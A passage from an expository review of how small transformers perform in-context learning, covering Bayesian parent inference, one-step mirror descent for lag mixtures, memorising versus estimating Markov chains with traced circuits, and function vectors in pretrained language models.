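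They also compared the learned attention matrix with log π entry by entry. Different matrices can produce the same attention, because adding a constant to a child token's column raises the scores of all candidate parents equally and the softmax cancels it. So they normalised each column before comparing. With 20 possible tokens, the summed difference per column averaged 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 2. Normalising the rows instead gave 0.35, which would have wrongly suggested a poor match. The column difference stayed below 0.05 for 10, 30 and 50 tokens, but rose to 0.137 in a run that also trained the output matrix and stopped after half as many steps.

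The largest errors in the unnormalised matrix were at transitions that almost never happen. Some had probabilities around e^−40, so their ideal weights are near −40. Training moves these weights slowly from zero, and they were still growing in magnitude after 50,000 steps. Such a network underestimates how strongly an almost impossible transition counts against a candidate, though it still treats the transition as strong evidence.

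The same attention patterns appeared in less restricted networks, including standard two-layer transformers with MLPs. In one of these, the prompt had ten samples, but only three of the five first-layer heads clearly copied from earlier samples. In an attention-only network, one head seemed to read several samples at once. When a head averages two samples, the second layer also compares the child in one sample with the candidate in the other, which adds noise.

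This evidence is more direct than matching attention maps, because it shows what the comparison matrix contains. The evidence is weaker for the standard transformers, because Wei and colleagues did not ablate or patch any heads and could compare only attention patterns and losses with the construction.

### Why the true parent wins

With enough samples, the attention converges on the true parent (Theorem 2). The theorem requires a minimum probability for every transition and for every token at each position, and it requires the parent to carry some information about its child. By the data processing inequality, information cannot increase as it passes along a chain, so a grandparent, or another child of the same parent, carries no more information about a token than the parent does. Under the theorem's conditions it carries strictly less, so the true parent has the highest expected value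 of log π, and its lead grows in proportion to the number of samples.

In the two-letter example, a token matches its parent 75% of the time and its grandparent 62.5% of the time. The parent gains an average of 0.27 nats per sample over a candidate that is practically independent of the token, so it takes about 20 samples to reach 5.5 nats, or odds of 243 to 1. The parent gains 0.14 nats per sample over the grandparent, so reaching the same odds takes about 40 samples.

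D'Angelo and colleagues could prove the corresponding claim for their normalised scores only in special cases. The logarithm makes the general proof possible because it relates the expected score directly to the information one token carries about another.

A related argument shows that training can find the parents early. At the start, the comparison matrix is zero, and each position attends equally to all earlier ones. Wei and colleagues calculated how much the forecast would improve if the score of candidate j rose slightly. The improvement is proportional to

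E[π(x_h | x_j) / μ(x_h)] − 1,

where x_h and x_j are the tokens at the two positions and μ gives the long-run frequency of each token. In the two-letter example, this is 0.25 for the parent, 0.125 for the grandparent and 0 for an independent candidate. The training signal thus favours the true parent from the first step (Theorem 3). A measured gradient showed the same pattern.

In Nichani and colleagues' work, a similar signal encodes one fixed graph in the weights. Here the graph changes with every prompt, so the network can only learn a way to recover it. The theorem assumes that the copying heads and the output table are already in place and that the initial forecasts equal the long-run frequencies. It therefore doesn't establish the order in which a network would learn the parts if it had to learn all of them.

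### Continuous values

The construction stops being exact when the tokens are vectors of real numbers. Wei and colleagues tested a linear dynamical system, in which each vector is a rotated copy of its parent, shrunk by a factor ρ, plus normally distributed noise. The log-likelihood of a candidate parent then has two parts that matter:

ρ / (1 − ρ²) · (product of the child and the rotated candidate) − ρ² / (2(1 − ρ²)) · ‖candidate‖².

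An attention score multiplies something from the child by something from the candidate, so it can produce the first part. The second part depends only on the candidate's squared length, and no comparison matrix can reproduce it (Proposition 2). Discrete tokens avoid this problem because the table can hold any number for each pair.

Without the second part, the network overrates large candidates. For example, with single numbers, no rotation, ρ = 0.8 and a child of 0.8, a candidate of 1 predicts the child exactly, while a candidate of 2 predicts 1.6. The full formula scores the first candidate 0.89 nats higher, but the product alone scores the second 1.78 nats higher.

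Over many samples, all positions have about the same average squared length, so the missing part matters less. This fits the experiments, in which the trained networks were clearly worse than Bayes with few samples and about as good with nearly 20. The proof covers only the restricted attention-only layout, and a feed-forward layer could in principle compute the squared lengths. The researchers initialized the position codes of at least one network in this experiment slightly in the direction of the construction, so the first-layer match is weaker evidence here than in the discrete case.

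### A hidden blend of lags

D'Angelo and Flammarion used a model that the statistician Adrian Raftery introduced in 1985, the mixture of transition distributions. For each new token, the process first picks a lag g between 1 and m, with probability λ_g. It then draws the token from the table row for the token g steps back. Averaged over the hidden choice of lag, the probability that token t is b is

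P(y_t = b | earlier tokens) = Σ λ_g π(b | y_{t−g}), with the sum over all lags g.

With four lags and five possible tokens, the model has 23 free parameters, while an unrestricted table over the last four tokens has 2,500. Each sequence has its own weights λ, drawn so that all blends are equally likely, and the network has to estimate them from that sequence alone. When one weight is 1, a single lag governs the sequence.

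The best possible forecast uses the posterior average of each weight. If the lag that produced each token were known, the average for lag g would be (1 + n_g) / (m + N), where n_g is the number of times lag g occurred and N is the total number of tokens counted. But the lags are hidden, and almost any of them could have produced any token. The likelihood is therefore a product of sums, and multiplying it out gives one term for every way of assigning lags to tokens. With four lags and 60 tokens, there are about 10³⁶ terms.

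This is why the Bayesian answer has no simple closed form. Grouping assignments that have the same count for each lag would reduce the sum to 39,711 terms. A computer can evaluate that sum, but a few attention layers could not plausibly do so. D'Angelo and Flammarion estimated the Bayesian answer by random sampling and looked for a method that needs less computation and that a transformer could use.

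### One step of mirror descent

One approach is to start with equal weights and adjust them to make the sequence more likely. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(λ) = Σ log(Σ λ_g π(y_t | y_{t−g})), with the outer sum over tokens t > m and the inner sum over lags g.

Its slope with respect to λ_g is

s_g = Σ π(y_t | y_{t−g}) / (Σ λ_h π(y_t | y_{t−h})), with the outer sum over tokens and the inner sum over lags h.

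Ordinary gradient ascent would add a multiple of the slope to each weight, but the results might be negative or fail to add up to one. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying:

new λ_g = λ_g exp(η s_g) / Σ λ_h exp(η s_h).

This update balances the expected gain in log-likelihood against the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old weights, and the step size η determines how far the weights move.

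With equal starting weights of 1/m, the slope becomes m · Σ r_t(g), where

r_t(g) = π(y_t | y_{t−g}) / Σ π(y_t | y_{t−h}), with the sum over all lags h.

This is the normalised score from the first layer of the lag circuit. Statisticians call it the responsibility of lag g for token t. The equal starting weights cancel, and one step gives

λ_g = exp(η m Σ r_t(g)) / Σ exp(η m Σ r_t(h)),

a softmax of summed responsibilities. For a sequence of T tokens, setting β = η m (T − m) turns this into a softmax of β times the average responsibility, which is the formula of the three-layer lag circuit.

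If the average responsibilities of two lags are 0.6 and 0.4 and β is 2, the softmax gives the first lag a weight of exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(0.8)), or about 0.60. A large β works well for a sequence with a single lag, but a blend of lags requires a moderate β.

Another standard method, expectation–maximisation, sets the new weights equal to the average responsibilities, so it would also give 0.6 here. When β equals the number of lags and the weights are close to equal, its update is nearly the same as that of mirror descent, so we can't tell from similar forecasts alone which method a network uses. However, softmax attention directly produces the exponential form of mirror descent.

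### How good is one step?

When there is little evidence, one step comes close to the Bayesian answer. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that a step of size 1/(m + 1) matches it to first order if the log-likelihood is treated as a straight line with a small slope (Theorem 1). For example, if a single token has probability 0.9 under lag 1 and 0.1 under lag 2, the exact posterior average for lag 1 is 0.633, and one step of size 1/3 gives 0.630.

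After ten such tokens in a row, the exact average is 0.91, but one step with the same η gives 0.995. The step size therefore has to shrink as the text grows. A bound on the curvature of the log-likelihood suggests a step size proportional to 1/T. The construction applies this scaling automatically, because its second layer averages the responsibilities and β stays fixed for a given length.

On long sequences, one step understates how uneven the blend is because its responsibilities start from equal weights, and no single β corrects this for all blends. The example below uses two letters and two lags, with a repeat probability of 0.9, and counts only tokens where the lags disagree.

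| True weight of lag 1 | Long-run average responsibility | β that recovers the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.564 | 3.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.692 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.788 | 5.1 |

Further steps would recompute the responsibilities with the improved weights. But repeating the update until it converges leads to the most likely weights, which generally differ from the posterior average and forecast less well. In the experiments, stopping after a few steps came closer to the Bayesian forecast.

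### Trained networks and further steps

D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks with one head per layer on blends of three, four or five lags, with sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. Both disentangled and standard attention networks matched the forecasts of the construction and of one mirror descent step. On short sequences, all of them were close to Bayes-optimal. On longer ones, the trained networks fell short of optimal by about as much as the one-step estimate did. This shortfall is better evidence for the mechanism than the agreement on short sequences, where any good method would give similar forecasts. The attention maps also had the expected structure, and after a softmax, the first layer's matrix closely resembled the true transition table.

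The training set-up was tailored to the construction. It omitted the ordinary output softmax, which would distort a blend that the network has already computed as probabilities, and used squared error as the loss. The loss covered only the last token, because a single β can't suit every length of text at once. For the comparison, the step size and the construction's β were tuned separately at each length. Training can find the one-step solution under these conditions, but the results don't show that a language model, which learns from every position with an output softmax, would use it.

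Five-layer networks did better, forecasting about as accurately as two steps of mirror descent. On longer sequences, the three training runs varied, and some results were slightly better than two steps. D'Angelo and Flammarion compare only accuracy here. They do not claim that the networks carry out two steps, and they have no construction for several steps. One difficulty may be that the second step requires new responsibilities for every earlier token, computed with weights estimated from the whole text, and a left-to-right network can't send those weights back to earlier positions.

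### Summed logs and summed responsibilities

As in the single-lag task, summing logs lets one impossible transition rule out a candidate, while summing responsibilities limits how much any one token can contribute. This limit loses information when a single parent or lag produced all the evidence. A blend requires some limit, because a lag that could not have produced one token may still have produced the others.

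Suppose that nine tokens have probability 0.9 under lag 1 and 0.1 under lag 2, while a tenth has probability 0 under lag 1 and 0.9 under lag 2. Summing log probabilities eliminates lag 1 because of the tenth token, even though the best-fitting blend gives lag 1 a weight of 0.89. The average responsibilities are 0.81 for lag 1 and 0.19 for lag 2. Summing logs also fails when every token is possible under both lags. In the two-letter example with a true weight of 0.6, lag 1's log score grows relative to lag 2's by an average of about 0.35 nats per token where the lags disagree. After 100 such tokens, a softmax of the log scores would give lag 1 nearly all the weight instead of 0.6.

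The two kinds of sum also explain the number of layers. A log-likelihood is a sum of table entries, so a single attention score can add them once the first layer has fetched the tokens. A responsibility is one lag's share of the total over all lags, so the network must divide by that total at each token before adding anything. In the network of D'Angelo and Flammarion, this division takes an extra softmax layer, for three in total. The two-layer network avoids the extra layer but needs one head for every sample.

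In the single-lag task, too, more heads can substitute for more layers. Wei and colleagues remark that a small change to their construction would give exact Bayesian weights there as well. One way is to have each first-layer head fetch the token at a different fixed distance, so that every position holds a copy of its own history. The second layer can then line up the current history with an earlier one, shifted by the lag, and add the log-probabilities of all the pairs. This takes more than a hundred heads for a 128-token sequence, so it is compatible with the results of D'Angelo and colleagues, whose two-layer networks failed with one or three heads per layer.

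All of these circuits rely on a transition table that stays the same throughout training. Feder and Urbanke tested a harder case in which both the structure and the tables are hidden. As in their 64-symbol test, each symbol stood for a pair whose halves followed separate Markov chains, with new tables for every sequence. This test used 16 symbols, and the pair each symbol stood for also changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's expected loss was 0.038 bits per token above that of a predictor given the true source, while the loss of a predictor that didn't use the pairs was 0.124 bits above the same baseline. Two-layer transformers were 0.134 and 0.143 bits above it in two runs, so they gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers, which also trained on four times as many sequences, reached 0.040 bits.

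## Recognising a memorised Markov chain or estimating a new one

In the lag and parent tasks, every training sequence shared one transition table, so the network could store it. In Deora and colleagues' experiments, every sequence had a new table, so the network had to estimate it from the prompt. A training set with a fixed number K of tables falls between these extremes. The network can store all K tables and work out which one the prompt comes from, or it can estimate the table afresh from the prompt. Researchers call the first option task retrieval and the second task learning.

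Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits a small transformer uses to recognise a memorised Markov chain and to estimate a new one. Each token is one of ten states, the next state depends only on the current one, and a sequence has up to 256 tokens. Before training, they drew K tables of transition probabilities at random, with all possible rows equally likely, and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of these K chains, picked at random. The network has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, represents each token with 64 numbers, and has about 91,000 weights in total. In their main experiments, they trained it for a million steps with K between 8 and 1,024.

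### What each option costs

The transition table of a ten-state Markov chain has ten rows with nine free probabilities each, or 90 in total. A sequence of 256 tokens visits each state about 25 times on average, so a model estimating a new chain has to infer each row's nine probabilities from about 25 observations. Identifying which of 64 memorised chains produced the sequence takes only 6 bits of information.

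Recognising a memorised chain gives a lower loss than estimating a new one. Bayesian averaging over 64 equally likely chains gives any text at least 1/64 of the probability that the true chain gives it, so over the whole sequence it loses at most 6 bits more than a predictor that knows the chain. The best possible estimator loses about 73 bits more than that predictor, or 0.2 nats per token, if the sequence visits all states equally often. At the end of the sequence, its expected loss on the next token is still 0.12 nats higher than the predictor's.

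Each doubling of K adds at most one bit to the information needed to identify the chain. An ideal predictor with unlimited memory would therefore do better with the list than without it at every K in these experiments. Estimating works better on chains outside the list, but the training loss never measures that. This leaves the question of why a trained network would estimate at all.

### Four strategies

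A network can recognise a memorised Markov chain or estimate a new one, using either single-state statistics (how often each state occurs) or pair statistics (how often one state follows another). Gibson and colleagues wrote down a Bayes predictor for each of the four combinations.

Both estimators add one to every count, as in the bigram estimate for sequences with random tables. With single-state statistics, the forecast for state b after n tokens is

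(n_b + 1) / (n + 10),

where n_b is the number of times b has occurred. With pair statistics, the formula is the same but counts only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

Both memorising predictors are Bayesian averages over the K stored tables. With pair statistics, the likelihood of chain k is the product of its transition probabilities along the sequence. With single-state statistics, the likelihood is the product of the states' long-run frequencies under that chain, as if the tokens were independent, but the forecast still uses the current state's row in each table.

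Suppose there are two letters, A and B, and two stored chains. One chain repeats the last letter with probability 0.9, and the other switches letters with probability 0.9. After the sequence A B A B A, the four strategies give quite different forecasts. The estimators add 2 to the denominator because there are two possible states.

| Strategy | Evidence in the prompt | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
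| Estimate from single states | Three As and two Bs | 0.43 |
| Estimate from pairs | B followed A both times | 0.75 |
| Memorise, using single states | Both chains use the letters equally often | 0.50 |
| Memorise, using pairs | Four switches, so odds of 6,561 to 1 | 0.90 |

If the sequence came from a third chain that switches 70% of the time, the pair memoriser would settle on 0.9, while the pair estimator would approach 0.7.

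With ten states, each transition provides on average 0.9 nats of evidence for the true chain over another random one. Single-state frequencies provide about a tenth as much, because random chains differ much less in their long-run frequencies than in their transitions. This agrees with simulations by Gibson and colleagues with 128 chains, in which the pair memoriser came close to its lowest loss after about 100 tokens and the single-state memoriser after about 1,000. The pair estimator caught up with the pair memoriser only at around 10,000 tokens.

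### How the number of training tasks changes the outcome

The question first came up in regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on noisy linear functions drawn from a fixed list. Each function had eight inputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. The ideal predictor for functions on the list averages the list's weight vectors, with each vector's share proportional to exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is its total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. For functions outside the list, ridge regression is ideal.

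Transformers trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the list-based average and did poorly on new functions. With longer lists, they moved towards ridge regression, although the list-based average would still have had a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of training sequences while keeping the list fixed. More training data moved the predictions away from ridge regression when the list had up to 16,384 functions, but closer to it when the list had 32,768. The threshold between these two effects rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

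Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise memory of a long list of functions could explain the transformer's performance on new ones. They replaced each stored function with a cloud of similar functions and tuned the size of the clouds for the best results on new functions. The transformer still did better than this blurred list. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a simplified model, where longer training raised the loss on new tasks when there were 10 training tasks but steadily lowered it when there were 100.

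Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, moved the question to Markov chains and identified the four strategies. They trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains. To test whether a network used pair statistics, they shuffled the prompt, which preserves the count of each state but destroys the order. To test whether it had memorised the training chains, they gave it a sequence from an unfamiliar chain and inferred a transition table from its predictions. If the network had memorised, this table should be closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of new random ones.

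These tests divided the combinations of K and training time into four regions, one for each strategy. A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the network's forecasts almost perfectly, even near the boundaries. With 128 chains, the forecasts for both trained and new chains improved sharply after about 600 steps, when the network began to estimate from pairs. With further training, those for new chains got worse as the network moved back to memorising. Researchers use the term "transience" for this loss of an earlier ability to generalise.

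Larger networks memorised more. When Park and colleagues made the token vectors four times as long, the network started estimating from pairs only at 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as with the shorter vectors. With two states instead of ten, the tables were so easy to store that the network did not start estimating even at 2,048 chains.

### Tracing the four circuits

Gibson and colleagues reproduced these four regions and traced a circuit for each. They treated each block's contribution to a later block's input as an edge in a graph, and counted 23 edges after separating the parts of the attention computation. They replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the forecasts changed.

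The edges with large effects formed a draft of each circuit. To test it, the researchers removed all the other edges at once, then tried adding or dropping individual edges. After a few corrections, the circuits retained much of the networks' performance. The memorising circuits came from a network trained on 32 chains and the estimating circuits from one trained on 1,024.

Both single-state circuits start with a first attention layer that averages over the whole sequence, which gives the frequency of each state. In the estimating circuit, the first MLP converts these frequencies directly into a forecast. In the memorising circuit, the two MLPs combine the frequencies with the current state to retrieve a row of a stored table.

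The network estimates from pairs using an induction head, whose second layer averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In the traced circuit, most of the information reaches the second attention layer through the first MLP, although an induction head doesn't require this.

The circuit that memorises from pairs works differently. Gibson and colleagues call its design encoder-pool-decoder. The first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the first MLP encodes the pair of states as a vector λ. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the sequence and averages these vectors:

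φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(x_{i−1}, x_i), with the sum over positions i up to n.

The average φ_n is a task vector, a compact representation of which chain the sequence comes from. The second MLP computes a forecast from φ_n and the current state x_n.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. If λ were the sum of a vector for the earlier state and a vector for the later one, the pairs AA and BB would have the same average as AB and BA, so averaging would lose the information about order. This is why the circuit needs an MLP before the averaging step. A simple encoding that would work has one coordinate per chain, holding the log-probability of the transition under that chain. Averaging then gives each chain's log-likelihood per token, much like the sums of logarithms that Wei and colleagues' network uses to compare parents. But the network has only 64 dimensions, so with more than 64 chains it has to use a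 more compact code.

### What the task vector carries

Activation patching gives the best evidence for this interpretation. Gibson and colleagues saved the second attention layer's output during a run on a sequence from chain B and inserted it into a run on a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted from B's transition table, but still used the current state from the A sequence. Changing the task vector is therefore enough to switch the network from one stored chain to another, and the current state reaches the decoder by a separate route. Patching the first attention layer's output had a similar effect in a network that memorised from single states.

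The task vector could contain either the pair frequencies or the posterior over chains. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to extract each from the vector and compared the results with those from vectors optimised for each purpose. When K was small enough for the size of the network, the task vectors were good for identifying the chain, but they never showed the same advantage for pair frequencies. This suggests that the network does much of the comparison between chains before the final MLP.

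The circuit becomes less clear-cut as K grows. With 64 or 128 chains, keeping only the traced edges reduced performance much more, and adding single edges back helped only a little. Patching still switched the chain, so the task vector remained important, but other connections also contributed.

The same design can also estimate new tables. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that kept only the encoder, the average and the decoder. When K was very large and the task vector had about 100 numbers, enough to hold the frequency of every pair of states, this network learned to forecast unfamiliar chains nearly as well as the pair estimator, without an induction head. When K was small, it memorised even when the vector had room for all the frequencies. A pooled task vector alone therefore does not prove that a network memorises.

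### Two thresholds in K

Early in training, the full network estimates from single states at every K. Its path after that depends on the number of chains.

| Number of chains | What the network does after the early stage |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises from single states, then gradually from pairs |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | It estimates from pairs, then memorises if training lasts long enough |
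| Above about 7,000 | It keeps estimating from pairs |

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold by the speed at which circuits form. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time at any K. Suppose the network's forecast is a mixture

g · (estimating circuit) + (1 − g) · (memorising circuit).

Training raises the estimating circuit's share, g, when that circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the other circuit does. Each circuit's learning signal is also proportional to its share, so the circuit that gains a larger share early learns faster and slows the other's learning, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

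Two interventions tested this. One reduced the learning signal for attention to the previous token to a tenth, which delays the induction head, and lengthened training tenfold to compensate. The network's computation on any given input stayed the same, but the threshold roughly doubled. The other sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

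Networks near the threshold also differed from each other. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, with different starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Few fell in between, as one would expect if an early lead reinforces itself.

The induction head is also slow to start forming. Its two attention layers are useful mainly in combination, so training at first does little to strengthen either. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues found two weak correlations that start the process. For example, the next state matches the one just before the current state slightly more often than chance, which encourages attention to the previous token. These correlations matter less in longer sequences, and the simplified theory correctly predicted how much longer the induction head takes to form in that case. The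 prediction failed for networks with rotary position codes, which the main network uses, so the theory does not fully explain the main network's timing.

The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. In the middle range, the network eventually gets a lower training loss than the ideal pair estimator, which is impossible without memorising. The delay before this happens grows steeply with the number of chains, K, and a curve fitted to the delay becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. The share of chains that a network memorises also falls as K grows, and extrapolating in a straight line puts it at zero at about 5,000. Both figures have to be extrapolated because a network that has not memorised yet might still do so later.

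A capacity limit is plausible because seven thousand tables contain 630,000 free probabilities, about seven times the number of weights in the network. In the simplified network, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold about tenfold, while the depth of the encoder had little effect. Building a vector that identifies the chain is apparently easier than retrieving the right probabilities from that vector.

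The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues resembles this upper threshold because both concern the direction in which further training moves the network. In their smaller network, the regression threshold rose when they added layers or lengthened the token vectors, as would be expected if capacity were the limit. In their larger network, lengthening the vectors did not change the threshold. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which studies retrieval and learning within one model, attributes the switch to the amount of data per task instead of capacity.

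### Circuits that share parts

One circuit can help another as well as compete with it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found such help in two-layer attention-only transformers that label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two labelled characters and a third to be labelled, which belongs to the same class as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 classes keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either copy the label from the matching example or recall it from its weights.

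To test whether the network took a character's label from the prompt or from its weights, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, but much later it gave the label it had learned for the character. It still depended on the prompt, because it was near chance when the correct label did not appear there. It used the prompt to narrow the choice to two labels and its weights to decide between them.

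Both strategies use almost the same second layer, which copies a label into the prediction. The first layer's heads attend to the previous token when the network copies from the matching example, and to their own position when it uses stored labels. Singh and colleagues put the fully trained second layer into earlier versions of the network, and each version from after the early plateau behaved almost as it had with its own second layer. Changes in the first layer must therefore account for the switch between strategies.

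Sharing a layer helps the copying strategy get started. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from prompt to prompt, so that only copying could work, networks learned very slowly. They learned quickly when given a second layer from a network that had fully learned to use stored labels. Yet networks that had fully learned the stored-label strategy never developed copying when later trained on data that allowed both strategies.

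In Gibson and colleagues' networks, both pair circuits share the first layer, which fetches the previous state, while the second layer changes from matching to averaging. This may make the later move from estimating to memorising easier, since half of the new circuit is already in place. Gibson and colleagues did not test this by transplanting layers.

Singh and colleagues also prevented the switch by making the matching example in the prompt identical to the query image. Copying the example's label then became as reliable as using the stored labels, and the network kept copying. The strategy that forms first may persist if it has no long-run disadvantage.

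### Speed of learning or a preference for simplicity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same changes without reference to circuits. They treat training as a Bayesian choice between a memorising predictor M and an estimating predictor G. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of M are

γ · N^(1−α) · (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β).

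L is a predictor's average loss on training sequences, and C is its complexity, measured by compressing its code and data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. The model then predicts the network's output as an average of M and G, weighted by these odds.

The memorising solution has to store the list of tasks, so its complexity grows with the length of the list. Early in training, this complexity outweighs its lower loss, and the model favours the generalising solution. The advantage in loss counts for more as training continues, so the model eventually switches to memorising, which makes generalisation transient. A longer list delays the switch because it makes the memorising solution more complex and shrinks its advantage in loss.

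Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. The formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including in conditions the researchers had not used to fit it. In regression, for instance, it explained 97% of the variance on average. The formula also predicted that the time until the switch would increase more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The measured times followed this prediction except at the last two points, where the switch came later than expected.

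The idea that learning speed determines whether a network memorises or generalises predates the work on Markov-chain circuits. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) proposed it, and Gibson and colleagues' interventions provide the strongest evidence for it. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous token doubled the lower threshold, even though it changes neither the loss nor the complexity of any of the ideal predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could match this result only if its constants were refitted. The formula also gives the same odds to networks with the same data and training time, so it does not explain why identical training sets led some networks to estimate and others to memorise.

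The experiment that gives the network the chain's identity is less decisive. Receiving the identity leaves the network less to compute, which makes memorising both simpler and faster, so both explanations predict a higher threshold. The results for wider MLPs are also ambiguous. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider MLPs memorised more and had a lower fitted penalty for complexity, but the extra width could also speed up memorising.

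The formula, however, gives numerical predictions for a wide range of training times and list lengths. Gibson and colleagues' account of the race does not predict the lower threshold, so they had to measure it in experiments. Both accounts could be right if the formula describes the typical course of training and the race determines what an individual network does near the threshold.

The two explanations differ more clearly in what they predict for very long training. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the model eventually memorises whenever memorising gives a lower loss, although this can take extremely long. For ten-state chains, the ideal memoriser keeps a large advantage at any practical K, so the formula would predict a switch to memorising even above 7,000 chains. A capacity limit would rule out that switch. Wurgaft and colleagues did see a slow drift towards memorising even with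 many tasks, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had concluded, but this was in the simpler urn task. Settling the question for Markov chains would take much longer training runs.

The two groups also use the word "Bayesian" differently. Raventós and colleagues call estimation non-Bayesian because it does not minimise the expected loss on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that estimation can be the Bayesian choice for a learner whose prior favours simple predictors.

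### What training settles and what the prompt settles

In all these experiments, training largely determines whether the network memorises or estimates. The prompt then determines which stored chain it uses, or the numbers in the estimated table. The log-odds in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula depend on training time and the number of tasks, and are the same for every prompt. The share g in Gibson and colleagues' mixture also results from training.

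Park and colleagues' results support this division. They fitted the shares of the four strategies using only sequences from chains the network had trained on. The same shares predicted how well the network would forecast new chains, including the decline during transience. This prediction would have failed if the network had switched to estimating whenever a chain was unfamiliar.

The prompt would provide enough evidence for such a switch. On a new random chain, a typical stored table loses 0.9 nats per token relative to the true table, while the pair estimator loses 0.2 on average over 256 tokens. A Bayesian selector that gave new chains even a small prior probability would therefore soon switch to estimating. But every training sequence came from the list, so new chains had zero probability in training, and learning the switch would not have lowered the training loss.

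## Function vectors: how language models carry the chosen task

Gibson and colleagues could switch a small network from one stored Markov chain to another by replacing a single vector. Pretrained language models contain something similar. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a capable model continues with "small", even though the prompt never names the rule. The model could also have repeated the last word, translated it or given a synonym. It learned all of these rules from ordinary text, so the examples mainly have to show which one applies.

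### One vector in place of the examples

In October 2023, two groups independently reported that a vector taken from a prompt containing examples of a task can make a model perform that task without any examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the early layers compress the examples into one vector at the final arrow, where the model predicts the answer, and that the later layers apply this vector to the last word. An ordinary run can't test this, because every layer can attend to both the examples and the last word, so they used two runs. In the first, a dummy word such as "plum" followed the examples, and they saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a certain layer. The second run contained only a new word and an arrow, and they replaced the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the saved vector. So the vector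 could not depend on the new word, and the later layers had no examples to read.

They tried this on 18 tasks, such as translating words, forming plurals and naming capitals, with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With patching, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% when they got neither examples nor a vector. Patching worked best at an intermediate layer.

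Another test left the examples in place and inserted a vector from a different task. When the examples used the past tense and the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With lists, a vector for picking the first item overrode examples of picking the last item in 78% of cases. The later layers therefore mostly follow the vector, even when they still have access to examples that contradict it.

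### Finding the heads that write the vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that produce this information. They first averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. Adding the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, made it give antonyms without examples 24.3% of the time. They then built a more effective vector from a few attention heads:

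1. For each head h, average its output at the last token over many prompts for task t. Call this average a(h, t).
2. Make prompts in which the words and answers are paired at random, so the examples no longer show the rule.
3. Run the model on these shuffled prompts, replace the output of one head with a(h, t), and measure the gain, P(correct answer with h patched) − P(correct answer without the patch).
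4. Average each head's gain over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. Add up a(h, t) over these heads. The sum is the function vector for task t, and adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt injects the task.

For example, if patching a head raises the probability of "small" from 0.05 to 0.12, the gain is 0.07. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The same heads are used for every task, and only their outputs differ. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

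The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, with the vector added about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

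These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore. Scores with shuffled examples are probably high because a list of capitals suggests the kind of answer even when the countries are in the wrong order. On 34 further tasks without examples, the vector brought GPT-J to 46.1% and the large Llama model to 74.2%.

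The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. With the English-to-French vector, it completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". Sometimes it also wrote the rest of the sentence in French, so the vector's effect is broader than translating one word.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chooses heads without patching. It ranks them by how much their average output on task prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text, and builds the function vector from these differences.

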